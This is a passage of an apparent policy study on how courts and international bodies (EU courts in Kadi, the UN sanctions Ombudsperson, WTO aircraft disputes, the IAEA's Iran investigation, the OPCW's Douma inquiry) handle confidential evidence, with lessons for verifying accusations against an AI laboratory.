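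The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, received his comments and kept him on the list. A lower EU court annulled this decision in 2010. The Commission, the Council and Britain appealed with the support of thirteen member states, as Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* recounts. They argued that a state had supplied the evidence in confidence.

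The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in July 2013. Its judgment sets out what should happen when an authority withholds evidence:

1. The authority gives the person at least the summary of reasons and considers the person's reply carefully and impartially.
2. If the person sues, the authority has to show that its reasons are well founded. The person does not have to disprove them.
3. The judges may ask for any relevant evidence, and the authority cannot refuse them on grounds of secrecy.
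4. If the authority produces nothing, the judges decide on what they have and disregard any reason that this material does not support.
5. If the authority shows the judges evidence but wants to keep it from the person, they check whether the secrecy is justified. If it is not, the authority must disclose the evidence or do without it.
6. If the secrecy is justified, the judges may have the person receive a summary. They then consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person could not answer it fully.

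One specific reason with enough proof can justify the sanction, even if all the others fail. In Kadi's case, all five failed. The judges found one too vague, an allegation that firms he owned in Albania had funnelled money to extremists, because it did not identify the firms, the extremists or the dates. The other four were specific enough for Kadi to answer, and he did. For example, the summary linked him to a charity that had supposedly joined al-Qaeda in June 2001, and he produced documents showing it had stopped operating by 1998. The Commission replied that the charity might still have existed legally, but had no evidence of a link to terrorism.

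The Commission had only the UN summary, as European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) notes, so it was not hiding a file from the judges. A government that bans an AI model because an ally says the model crossed a red line would be in the same position. Under the *Kadi* rules, the ban would fail in court unless the ally supplied evidence or the open material proved the case.

### The sanctions Ombudsperson

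The Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson in 2009 to review people's requests to be removed from the al-Qaeda sanctions list. The first, Kimberly Prost, tried to get as much information as possible from states, according to UN News' *Security Council stresses need for due process in Al-Qaida sanctions regime* (2011). Neither she nor her successors could compel states to provide any.

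The Ombudsperson signs agreements with individual states that settle in advance how each state will share classified material and how that material may appear in a report. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) records 22 such agreements. In 2017 the states with agreements included the United States, Britain and France but not Russia or China (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2017). States often do not cooperate, and seven of those asked for information in the two cases that ended between March and September 2024 never replied.

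One of the two cases was Yassine Chekkouri's. His request reached the committee in June 2023. The Ombudsperson gathered information from states for six months, then spent four months in a dialogue that included an interview. The Ombudsperson reported to the committee in April 2024, and the committee removed Chekkouri from its sanctions list in August.

Two weeks later Chekkouri received the Ombudsperson's report with security-sensitive passages removed. Before a rule change in June 2024, the Security Council provided only for a summary. Listed people now learn much more about the reasoning, but they receive the report only after the committee has decided.

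Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee opposes it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. The five permanent members have a veto there. The Court of Justice still held in *Kadi* that the UN procedure did not give listed people effective judicial protection.

By September 2024 the committee had granted 71 of the 102 requests that had gone through the full procedure, or 70 percent. The share has fallen since the first 88 cases, which led to 65 removals (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021); only six of the next 14 requests succeeded. Neither figure measures how many listings were mistakes, because the Ombudsperson asks whether there are grounds to keep someone on the list now, not whether the original decision was right.

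States A and B could appoint a similar intermediary and agree on the terms of access before any accusation arose, but they would need a faster procedure. Chekkouri waited 14 months for a decision while the sanctions remained in force. A ban of that length might destroy most of an AI model's commercial value, even if the intermediary eventually cleared the model.

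## Company secrets in World Trade Organization disputes, 1999 to 2020

Disputes over aircraft subsidies at the World Trade Organization (WTO) depended on figures that a rival manufacturer would want to see. WTO panels decide whether one government has broken trade rules at another's expense. Under those rules, a government loan counts as a subsidy only if its terms are better than those available on the market, so the panel needs to know the interest rate, the repayment terms and the risk. If the complaining government also has to show that its own manufacturer lost sales because of the subsidy, the panel needs to know what each company offered the airlines.

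### Canada, Brazil and the second safe

In 1998 Brazil challenged Canada's support for Bombardier, a rival of the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer. Canada expected to need confidential company documents for its defence and asked the panel for special rules to protect them.

The WTO's *Canada* (1999) recounts an earlier case without such rules, in which the United States accused Indonesia of harming the American car industry but was reluctant to submit company data without extra protection. The panel in that case invited the United States to propose a procedure, but it never did. The panel then refused to accept confidentiality as an excuse for missing proof, and the claim failed. If State A accused State B's laboratory, it would likewise have to submit its best evidence or risk losing.

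Canada proposed keeping the documents in a locked cabinet at the WTO's offices in Geneva. People who had signed a non-disclosure declaration could read them there and take summary notes, but could not copy them. Employees of aircraft manufacturers could not read them. Brazil was receptive but wanted its outside experts to have access, and said that making everyone travel to Geneva would hamper its reply. It also wanted access for third parties, the other governments with an interest in the case.

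The panel accepted much of this. At Brazil's request, it also required each side to deliver a copy of its confidential documents to the other side's Geneva mission, which had to keep them in a safe in a locked room. Canada then refused to hand over confidential data unless the companies concerned released it. It objected that its opponent had a commercial interest in the secrets and that WTO rules set no penalty for a leak.

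The panel asked why the second safe mattered, since a dishonest reader could have copied a document out by hand under Canada's own plan. Canada replied that a photocopy does more damage than notes. An airline could show one manufacturer a copy of its competitor's offer to force the price down, but handwritten notes of uncertain origin would be less persuasive. That distinction is reasonable for prices but fails for instructions on growing a pathogen, which work just as well in handwriting.

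Both governments appealed and asked the WTO's Appellate Body to adopt the panel's confidentiality procedures for the appeal. The European Communities, a third party, objected that a government unable to accept the procedures would lose access to evidence in its own case, and that letting another state inspect a safe inside a diplomatic mission amounted to waiving the mission's immunity. In its report, also titled *Canada* (1999), the Appellate Body declined the request, reasoning that WTO rules already obliged governments to keep the proceedings confidential.

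The Appellate Body was stricter about Canada's refusal to supply evidence. The panel had asked for the terms on which a Canadian export agency financed an aircraft sale to the airline ASA, and Canada had not provided them. According to the WTO appeal report, a government has a duty to answer such a request even if its accuser has not yet made out a case. If the government refuses, the panel may infer that the missing documents would have hurt the government's case. The Appellate Body also found it "curious" that Canada wanted the appeal to use procedures that Canada itself had called inadequate.

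Canada still won on this point. The panel had declined to draw the inference because Brazil had not tried to show that the loan was cheaper than a commercial one. The Appellate Body said it might well have decided otherwise, but it let the finding stand. Brazil tried again with a second panel. In the WTO's *Communication of 21 May 2001 from Brazil to the Panel* (2001), it asked that panel to demand Canada's financing documents.

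This rule helps an accuser less than the trial judge's ruling helped the widows in *Reynolds*, where the Air Force's refusal was enough to establish negligence. A WTO panel treats a refusal as one fact among others. If State B's laboratory withheld its safety tests, State A would still need other evidence, such as the transcripts.

### How the Airbus and Boeing cases protected evidence

The United States brought a case over European support for Airbus in 2004. The European Union answered with a case over American support for Boeing, which it put at $23.7 billion, Third World Network reported. Much of the Airbus case concerned "launch aid", government loans for developing a new aircraft. Airbus repaid the loans through a levy on each plane it delivered, so it repaid them in full only if the model sold well. To compare such a loan with a commercial one, a panel has to estimate the risk that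 the aircraft will sell poorly, and the evidence for that risk includes the manufacturer's forecasts and business plans.

The Airbus case reached the Appellate Body in July 2010. In a procedural ruling the next month, the Appellate Body adopted special confidentiality procedures of the kind it had refused in 1999. It held that adjudicators must decide by objective criteria which information deserves extra protection, even when both sides agree on secrecy, and that the protection should go no further than the risk of harm requires. It weighed that risk against the parties' right to due process, third parties' right to take part, and the interest of all WTO members in a sound process.

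The most detailed rules available divide company secrets into two tiers. They date from July 2012, when a new panel was examining whether Europe had complied with the first rulings, and appear in the annexes to the WTO's *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft*.

| | Business confidential information (BCI) | Highly sensitive business information (HSBI) |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Not public, and disclosure could harm the company | Not public, and disclosure could cause exceptional harm |
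| Examples | Launch-aid contracts; price trends shown as an index | Actual prices, sales campaigns, business plans, production costs |
| Readers on each side | Approved officials and outside advisers, as few as possible | At most 30 officials and 20 outside advisers |
| Readers for each third party | At most five | None |
| Sending it electronically | By secure email only | Forbidden |

If the European Union submitted an Airbus price list, it had to mark the list as highly sensitive, in double square brackets. The United States could object to the label, and the panel would decide. If the European Union lost, it could downgrade or withdraw the document.

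One copy went into a combination safe at the WTO. The European Union kept another at its delegation in Washington, in a locked room open to approved American readers from nine to five on working days. They could not bring in recording or transmitting devices, and a log recorded what each person read. They worked on a sealed laptop or on a computer with no network connection. Printouts were on coloured paper and had to stay in a safe or be destroyed at the end of the session. Readers could leave with handwritten notes, or with totals and averages they had calculated on the computer.

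This arrangement met much of Canada's objection from the earlier case, because the original data stayed on premises controlled by the government that had supplied it. But when a government quoted highly sensitive data in its written arguments, it put that data in a separate appendix and gave the other side two copies of the appendix on read-only discs.

Boeing's employees could not see the price list, but its outside lawyers could if the United States listed them for access and a professional body could discipline them for a leak. Unlike British special advocates, these lawyers could still talk to the company after reading the secrets, as long as they did not reveal them.

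Third parties could go to a WTO reading room or another secure site to read the less sensitive material in the written submissions, and could take handwritten notes. They had to keep the notes in a locked container and tell the two main parties which room it was in.

At the April 2013 hearing, the WTO filmed the opening arguments. When a speaker was about to mention information from either tier, the film crew left the room. People without clearance for highly sensitive information also left before anyone discussed it. Each side could check the recording and have passages deleted before the WTO showed it to journalists, campaign groups and members of the public two days later. The WTO planned a similar procedure for the 2017 appeal hearing. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2017) reported that the public would see only the opening statements, in a delayed broadcast.

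When the case ended, the parties had to return or destroy the confidential documents, and the hard drives of the stand-alone computers had to be destroyed. The WTO kept a sealed electronic set of the less sensitive documents. An AI agreement might do better to keep everything under seal so that it could be checked later. The families of the engineers killed in the B-29 crash could check the Air Force's claim of secrecy decades later only because the accident report had survived.

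The confidentiality rules themselves led to disputes and delays. In May 2013 the European Union accused the United States of breaking them and of gaining unauthorised access to European secrets, and the panel had to rule on both complaints. In the appeal that began in late 2016, the WTO said its report would be late partly because of the work of adopting and following confidentiality procedures.

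### What an outsider can learn from a redacted finding

The Appellate Body removed confidential passages from the published versions of its compliance reports on Airbus (the WTO's *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft*, 2018) and Boeing (the WTO's *United States*, 2019). California's 2025 AI law similarly lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish.

Under the 2012 rules, a redacted submission must still allow "a reasonable understanding of its substance". No government may classify a general legal conclusion as highly sensitive, even if it rests entirely on highly sensitive data. The rules' example is a conclusion that a manufacturer undercut its competitor's prices. A panel can therefore publish that conclusion while withholding every price behind it.

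The main finding on launch aid, as the United States summarised it, was that European governments had charged Airbus less interest than a commercial lender would have. If a report stated this finding but blacked out both interest rates, an outsider could still see that the panel had compared the loan with the market, which is the right legal test. If the report also explained how the panel estimated the commercial rate, an economist could criticise the method. But no outsider could check the arithmetic or tell whether the gap was a tenth of a percentage point or five points.

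The other party can check the figures. Europe's lawyers had both rates and good reason to look for mistakes, and they could appeal if the panel misapplied the law. Outside readers of the report rely on their scrutiny as well as on the panel. If State A showed its transcripts to a panel without showing the other party, the published finding might look the same, but nobody with a reason to challenge the evidence would have seen it.

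Redaction also makes it harder to judge what governments say about a ruling. After the first Airbus appeal in 2011, the United States (2011) told WTO members that the subsidies totaled about $18 billion and had seriously harmed its aircraft industry. The European account, carried by Wired-Gov, said any subsidy in the loans was nowhere near $15–20 billion and the economic impact was very limited. The two sides disagreed partly about what should count as a subsidy, which the public could follow from the legal reasoning. But readers without the sales and loan data would have had trouble checking either side's account of the damage.

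### Retaliation on a partly closed record

In October 2019 a WTO arbitrator allowed the United States to retaliate against about $7.5 billion a year of European trade over the Airbus subsidies. In October 2020 the European Union won the right to retaliate against up to about $4 billion a year of American trade over the Boeing subsidies. Each side imposed tariffs on the other's aircraft and on unrelated goods, including European wine and American spirits, and both suspended them in 2021. The annexes to the Airbus award, also published as the WTO's *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft*, carry a notice that confidential information has been deleted.

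The size of the Boeing award is hard to understand without the closed evidence. Third World Network reported that, after the 2019 appeal, the US trade office said only one American measure still broke the rules, a Washington State tax break worth about $100 million a year. The award was about forty times that amount because the arbitrator measured the harm to Airbus, including lost aircraft sales, rather than the cost of the tax break. Estimating that harm requires the price and order information that the manufacturers most wanted to protect.

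Importers of wine and spirits therefore paid tariffs whose size they could not fully check, under a system their governments had agreed to in advance. WTO members adopt a panel's report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, and the winner imposes the retaliation itself. No other government had to study the evidence and decide whether to join in. The awards show that two states will act on evidence they have both examined, but they are much weaker evidence that other states would join sanctions against State B over test results they had never seen.

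### How far the method suits AI evidence

In the aircraft cases, the United States was reading Airbus's secrets while Europe was reading Boeing's, so either could respond to a leak by leaking the other's secrets. This gave both sides a reason to follow the rules. Such mutual exposure does not guarantee cooperation, since Canada and Brazil also had cases against each other in 1999 and Canada still withheld its data. If State A has no leading AI laboratory of its own, State B has less to leak in return.

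The laboratory's test results would fit the WTO system well. State A's outside experts could study them in a locked room at State B's embassy, while State A's AI companies would have no access to them. The laboratory could answer any misreading because it would know its own results.

Model weights are harder to protect. A locked room helps somewhat, because nobody can copy out billions of numbers by hand, and experts could test the model on a computer inside the room without taking the file away. But a copy of a leading model would attract far more determined thieves than a price list. Keeping the model at the laboratory and bringing the experts there would be safer, although State A would then have to make sure that the laboratory had given them the right model.

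The method is least suited to dangerous outputs. Its rules allow up to 50 readers on each side and let them leave with handwritten notes, but a few lines about a failed step in growing a pathogen may be all an attacker is missing. Even if readers return or destroy their copies as promised, they can remember what they read. A working recipe also stays dangerous and threatens people in every country, whereas a leaked price loses its value as airlines sign new contracts. An AI panel would have to allow far fewer readers and would probably have to forbid notes.

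State A could not use this process for its intercepted message. WTO rules forbid either side from communicating privately with a panel, so approved readers from State B would have to see the message. The 2012 rules allowed for documents that the European Union classified as secret, but left the EU to propose suitable protection if it ever submitted one.

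## The nuclear inspectors' case on Iran and its reliance on intelligence, 2005 to 2026

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states without nuclear weapons are not secretly building them. Governments can brief the Agency in private, which they cannot do with a WTO panel. From 2005 the Agency used such briefings to build a detailed case that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. Outsiders can now check parts of that case, because Israeli agents seized a large collection of Iranian papers in 2018 and inspectors later took samples at several of the suspected sites.

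### Why states give the Agency their secrets

The Agency used to spend most of its effort on routine inspections of sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, it learned that Iraq had hidden a massive weapons programme from its inspectors. It then put more effort into finding hidden work, although many member states did not follow the change (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2012). Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so they need to know where to look. The Agency's early request to inspect the Kalaye Electric Company in Iran apparently drew on intelligence from one or more states, according to a paper from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank.

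Governments have reasons to keep such tips to themselves. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, a draft book chapter, Carnegie and Carson say a state faces a "disclosure dilemma" when revealing information would help enforce a rule but would also let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt that state. A spy satellite's owner faces no dilemma if the target already knows about the satellite or cannot afford to move its facility underground.

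In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act, but they kept quiet. In 1962, by contrast, the United States had published intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba. The director of the CIA wrote the following year that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

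Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can serve as a "bank vault" for secrets. If so, states should share more with one that protects secrets better. To test this, they collected data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the Agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

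The evidence has limits. The catalogue entry for *Replication Data for: The Disclosure Dilemma* lists declassified CIA files among the sources, and these probably contain more about American intelligence sharing than about other countries'. The IAEA was also looking harder for hidden sites after Iraq, so states may have shared more partly because inspectors had more use for tips. A fall in suspected facilities could mean less cheating or better concealment. The data also cannot show whether the shared intelligence was true. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that their solution gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence, because those states choose what to hand over.

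### The 2011 annex

In 2005 the Agency learned of a collection of material it later called the "alleged studies documentation". A member state that the Agency did not name had supplied it. The collection ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings. It described work on a uranium compound, tests of high explosives and the redesign of the nose of Iran's Shahab 3 missile to carry a new payload.

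The IAEA set out its full case in November 2011, in an annex to its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011). By then more than ten member states had provided information, including records of purchases, travel and payments. The Agency had added satellite images, published research, its own inspection results and information from Iran. Its staff had also interviewed people involved, including a member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran with enrichment technology.

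The annex describes several ways in which the Agency tested this material:

- It questioned the state that had supplied the alleged studies about its forensic tests on the papers and about its underlying sources.
- It compared information from different sources to see whether the technical content, names and dates agreed. For example, the dimensions of an explosive system described by one state matched those of the payload in the missile drawings.
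- It confirmed by three separate routes, including a meeting with the man himself, that a foreign weapons expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002.
- It asked experts from states that had not supplied the missile papers what the payload could be. They ruled out the non-nuclear alternatives that would also explode in the air.

The allegations covered twelve areas, from management and purchasing to preparations for a nuclear test. According to the Agency, Iran had run a structured programme until senior officials ordered a halt at the end of 2003. The Agency said some work might still have been going on in 2011. The annex also alleged that Iran had installed a large chamber for explosives tests at Parchin, a military site, in 2000.

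The Agency judged the information to be "overall, credible", which allows for individual items being wrong. The number of contributing states makes parts of the case look more widely sourced than they were. A single state supplied the alleged studies, and many of the other allegations are attributed only to "a Member State". The annex does not name the states, so a reader cannot tell how many allegations came from the same one, or whether two governments were passing on the same informant's story. The Agency acknowledged that it knew much less about the period after 2003.

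### Iran's objections

Between February and May 2008 the Agency presented the alleged studies to Iran and asked for explanations. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment, in which it confirmed some of the people, places and organisations named in the documents but called the documents forged and the data fabricated. Iran argued that someone could easily have manipulated the files because they were electronic. At a meeting in May, it also accepted that the missile information, if true, would describe a nuclear weapons programme.

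The Agency answered that the papers were too numerous and complex to be likely forgeries. Its staff had studied the missile reports at length and found them consistent with each other and with outside information. This is a good reply to the claim that someone invented the whole collection, but a weaker one to the possibility that someone added a few false pages to a genuine collection, because the genuine pages would pass the same tests.

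Iran also complained that it had to respond to documents it could not examine in full. The Agency accepted part of this complaint. It reported in 2008 that the states supplying the material had not authorised it to give Iran copies of much of it. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, later urged those states to let the Agency share more.

By the standard of the European terrorism cases, Iran probably had an adequate summary of the evidence. It knew which workshops, people and projects the accusation concerned, and it could have let inspectors into the workshops but refused. But a summary is of little use to someone who alleges forgery, because only the original files could show traces of tampering. If State B said that State A had forged its transcripts, the panel would need independent experts who could examine the original recordings.

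### Robert Kelley and the retyped document

Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer and former director at the IAEA, criticised the annex in a Bloomberg article that SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, republished in January 2012. He accepted that Iran had once had a weapons programme and suspected it might still have one. But he pointed out that all but three of the items offered as evidence were undated or referred to events before 2004. The annex therefore contained little evidence on whether Iran had restarted the work.

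Two of the three later items concerned computer models of a warhead and experiments with explosives. The Agency attributed them only to "two Member States", so nobody outside the Agency could judge the sources. The third was a four-year plan to develop a neutron source, the part of a bomb that starts the chain reaction. Kelley connected the plan with a two-page document that the Agency received in 2009. The document had no date, official markings or record of who had held it, and its language suggested that the writer was not a native speaker of Farsi. Kelley wrote that ElBaradei had rejected the document before The Times of London published it.

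Kelley had reason to be suspicious, because he had served on the Agency's team in Iraq. In 1995 the Agency received papers suggesting that Iraq had resumed its nuclear programme, and quickly found they were forged. Before the 2003 war it received more forged papers, about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

The Washington-based Institute for Science and International Security had already offered an explanation for the missing markings in *Questions and Answers regarding Iranian document* (2010). It said the newspaper's source had removed the headings and retyped the Farsi text to protect intelligence. The institute understood that the IAEA had received the document in a different form. It acknowledged that the document was harder to check publicly without an original, and argued that the source would badly damage its credibility if the document turned out to be forged.

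Retyping could explain the missing headings and the odd word-processing, but it does not show that the text was genuine. Changes made to protect a source can remove the details an expert would use to detect a forgery. State A would run the same risk if it published a cleaned-up transcript without leaving the original recording with someone both sides trusted.

Kelley told The Real News Network that the Agency should let outside experts review its data. In March 2012 Ynetnews reported that several other former officials had accused ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, of pro-Western bias and of relying too much on unverified intelligence. One was Hans Blix, a former head of the Agency, according to Radio Zamaneh's *IAEA chief accused of Western bias over Iran disputes*. According to the IAEA, when Amano presented the Agency's final assessment in 2015, he said that it was, like all his reports,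 "factual, technically sound and balanced".

### The reassessment of 2015

In July 2015, during talks on a wider nuclear deal, Iran agreed to help the IAEA settle the outstanding questions by the end of the year. Iran submitted written explanations, met IAEA experts and let them visit some of the places named in the annex. This process led to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

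The evidence for some allegations became stronger. Iran confirmed much of what the Agency knew about the organisations involved, but denied that they had run a weapons programme. Inspectors found that two workshops they visited matched the descriptions in the alleged studies. This made it harder to believe that someone had invented the papers, but it did not show what the workshops had made. The Agency also concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. This supported one of the items Kelley had questioned, although the Agency described the calculations as incomplete and fragmented.

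Other allegations became weaker. The Agency found no sign of an undeclared system for producing nuclear fuel beyond what Iran had already admitted. In 2011 it had measured 19.8 kg less uranium at one laboratory than Iran had reported, but it now attributed the difference to normal measurement uncertainty. It also found one of its indicators for neutron-source work less convincing than before. It had received no new information since 2011 on test preparations or the missile's firing system.

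In *Next Steps Forward for the IAEA and Iran*, posted in January 2013, Kelley (2013) had also called the reasons for visiting Parchin tenuous and said that inspectors could find traces of uranium even after heavy cleaning. Satellite images showed that Iran had demolished five structures at the location and scraped the ground after the Agency asked for access in February 2012.

Inspectors reached the building in September 2015 and found no chamber. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained none of the compounds that such storage should have left. They did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. New satellite images suggested that a large cylinder had been there in 2000. The Agency rejected Iran's account and said that the work on the site had seriously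 undermined its verification work.

The Agency concluded that some work had continued after 2003, but not as a coordinated effort. In the closing passage, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, it added that the work had not gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and acquiring certain skills. It had no credible sign of weapons work after 2009.

### The archive taken from Tehran

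On 30 April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israel had removed part of a secret nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. The removed material included about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, which Israeli officials thought was a fifth of the archive. Israel gave full copies of this material to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France.

Six Harvard researchers travelled to Israel for a briefing in January 2019. In *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019) concluded that Iran's leaders had approved a plan to build five nuclear weapons and carry out an underground test. By late 2003 Iran had apparently finished a weapon design and was preparing to manufacture the parts, but it had hardly begun to produce the nuclear material. The researchers therefore called the Agency's 2015 judgement about "feasibility" studies incorrect.

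The researchers acknowledged that they saw only documents chosen by Israeli officials, could not read Farsi and had no expert in authentication. They also could not tell whether other papers in the archive supported Iran's innocence on some points. They still thought the documents' detail and consistency with public records made a convincing case that the archive was real. Iran said it was absurd to think it would leave such papers in a "random warehouse".

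The archive also included weapon designs too detailed to publish safely, which the Israelis had blurred in the briefing. A former Israeli official proposed putting the whole archive online so that anyone could analyse it, but the researchers advised against this because of the designs.

If the archive is genuine, the main allegations fared as follows.

| Allegation in 2011 | IAEA assessment in 2015 | What the archive was said to show | Outcome |
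|---|---|---|---|
| Iran ran a structured weapons programme until the end of 2003 | A suitable organisation existed, but work stayed at the level of studies | An approved plan for five weapons and a finished design | Borne out; the 2015 assessment understated it |
| Some work may have continued afterwards | Some did, without coordination | Coordinated work continued, partly in secret; the papers largely end in the mid-2000s | Borne out for the first years, open for later ones |
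| Iran installed an explosives chamber at Parchin | Images supported a large cylinder | Photographs of the chamber and a second test chamber | Borne out |
| Iran sought a secret source of uranium for a warhead | No sign of an undeclared fuel system | Work on separate centrifuges and a budget for buying enriched uranium abroad | Largely dropped in 2015, then reopened |
| Iran received weapon design information from smugglers | No activity traced directly to it | Several foreign designs, which Iran refined into its own | Dropped in 2015, then supported |
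| Iran prepared for a nuclear test | No new information | Iran was choosing test sites | Supported by the archive |
| Neutron-source work continued after 2004 | No firm conclusion | Explosive tests of a neutron source, but little on later years | Early work supported, later work open |

The two-page document remains in dispute. *Neutron Source*, a paper from the Institute for Science and International Security, called it "increasingly legitimate" because the archive recorded officials in 2003 discussing how to hide neutron research. But the document dates from 2007, later than most of the archive, and the institute was defending its own earlier reading.

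The archive is also an imperfect check on the Agency's earlier sources. Israel had campaigned against Iran's nuclear programme for years and chose what outsiders saw of the archive. Since the Agency had not said who supplied its earlier information, the public could not tell whether the archive came from a new source or one that had contributed to the 2011 annex.

Some of the binders concerned Iran's dealings with the IAEA. Israeli officials said they showed that Iran had penetrated the Agency and sometimes knew in advance what inspectors would ask. If so, the Agency had failed to keep confidential information from the government it was investigating.

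### Uranium samples and the finding of June 2025

Inspectors then collected physical evidence. In September 2018, Netanyahu had publicly identified a second warehouse, at Turquzabad near Tehran. Satellite images showed that Iran had been emptying it since his first announcement. Inspectors visited Turquzabad in 2019 and two other undeclared sites, Varamin and "Marivan", in 2020. The IAEA (2025) reported that they found particles of processed uranium at all three. The 2011 annex had placed a large explosives experiment in the Marivan region, which the 2015 assessment corrected to a location called "Marivan".

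This was close to how Acton recommends dividing the work between intelligence agencies and inspectors. The Agency also told Iran in detail what its questions were based on, so Iran had a better chance to answer them than in 2008.

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported its conclusions in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. It found that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Turquzabad, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian (in Tehran), and it connected the sites to a structured programme that had lasted until the early 2000s. According to Malaya's *Damning IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, Iran used uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian to make explosively driven neutron sources at least twice in 2003.

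VOV World's *Iran rejects IAEA report on nuclear activities* reports that Iran accused Israel of feeding the Agency false information. In a formal reply, Iran said its security services had found further clues that sabotage had contaminated the sites. The Agency did not consider Iran's explanations technically credible.

On 12 June the Agency's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, the treaty that obliges it to declare its nuclear material. The resolution, also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), cited the unexplained particles, Iran's failure to account for missing material and equipment, and its refusal to follow a rule on declaring new facilities early.

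The Board could reach that finding without deciding whether every page of the alleged studies was authentic. Iran had a duty to declare its nuclear material and explain any found at undeclared sites, so the particles and the lack of a credible explanation were enough to support the finding. The finding did not establish that Iran was building a weapon in 2025.

The inspectors soon had less access. The IAEA's later report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), states that Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June and that the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran then passed a law halting cooperation with the Agency but remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Space War. In early 2026 the Agency was still urging Iran to allow inspections of all its nuclear sites, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA report says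 Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*.

An AI agreement could copy the duty to explain by requiring every laboratory to keep its safety test results and account for any gap in them. A gap that the laboratory could not explain would then be a breach in itself, whatever State A's intercepted message proved. But the laboratory could alter its records far more easily than Iran could remove every particle of uranium from a building, so inspectors would need sealed copies made before the dispute began.

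## The Douma chemical attack and the dispute over undisclosed evidence, 2018 to 2026

In its case on Iran, the IAEA protected secrets that governments had shared with it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, had more need to protect people. Its inspectors investigated a 2018 gas attack in the Syrian town of Douma and withheld the names of their witnesses, laboratories and outside experts. Leaks later revealed that some OPCW staff doubted the findings, and outsiders had to judge the dispute without seeing most of the evidence.

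### Two teams with different tasks

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission investigated whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* points out that the mission had no mandate to name the culprit. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted to give the organisation that task, and it created an Investigation and Identification Team, which began work a year later. Russia maintained that the vote had exceeded the member states' powers.

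According to the OPCW (2023), the Identification Team establishes facts but cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state broke the treaty. Its reports go to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and governments decide what to do about them.

### How the OPCW handles evidence

Inspectors keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held a sample since they collected or received it. Staff at the OPCW's own laboratory check the seals, divide the samples and send portions to outside "designated" laboratories, which have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. The staff also send control samples, some containing a known chemical and some clean, to catch errors such as a laboratory reporting the chemical in a clean control. The Mission used two designated laboratories for Douma and did not name them.

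The accused state also receives a share of the samples. The OPCW (2019) said in written answers to Syria and Russia that it had given Syria portions of all 81 samples that inspectors collected in Douma. Russia complained that the OPCW had split the samples in the Netherlands rather than in Syria, and had handed over Syria's portions only under pressure, six months after the fieldwork. Syria could still test the samples itself, whereas Iran could not get copies of many of the documents the IAEA used as evidence against it.

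The OPCW does not tell member states whom it has interviewed. Its Fact-Finding Mission spoke to 39 witnesses about Douma, 13 of them in Damascus, and published one combined summary of their accounts. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* objected that the summary hid gaps and contradictions between witnesses. The Mission could have numbered the witnesses and set out where they disagreed, but in a besieged town, a detail such as which staircase someone ran down might have identified them to the security services.

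Both teams drew a conclusion when they had "reasonable grounds" for it, meaning a sufficient and reliable body of information. International fact-finding bodies commonly use this standard, which is lower than the proof a criminal court requires. Investigators look at whether independent kinds of evidence agree, so one doubtful item does not necessarily invalidate the conclusion.

### From the attack to the 2019 report

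Syrian forces had besieged the rebel-held suburbs east of Damascus since 2013, and by April 2018 Douma was the last to hold out. Surrender talks collapsed on 6 April and heavy air strikes resumed. The next evening, reports of a gas attack spread on social media. Videos showed bodies in an apartment block that had a yellow gas cylinder on its roof terrace. A similar cylinder lay on a bed in an empty building nearby that had a large hole in its roof. Within hours, the rebels agreed to surrender.

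On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response. OPCW inspectors did not reach the apartment block until 21 April, so the strikes came before they could take samples there. The OPCW's eventual finding would therefore also affect whether the strikes looked justified. Syria and Russia said that rebels and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation, had staged the attack with Western support.

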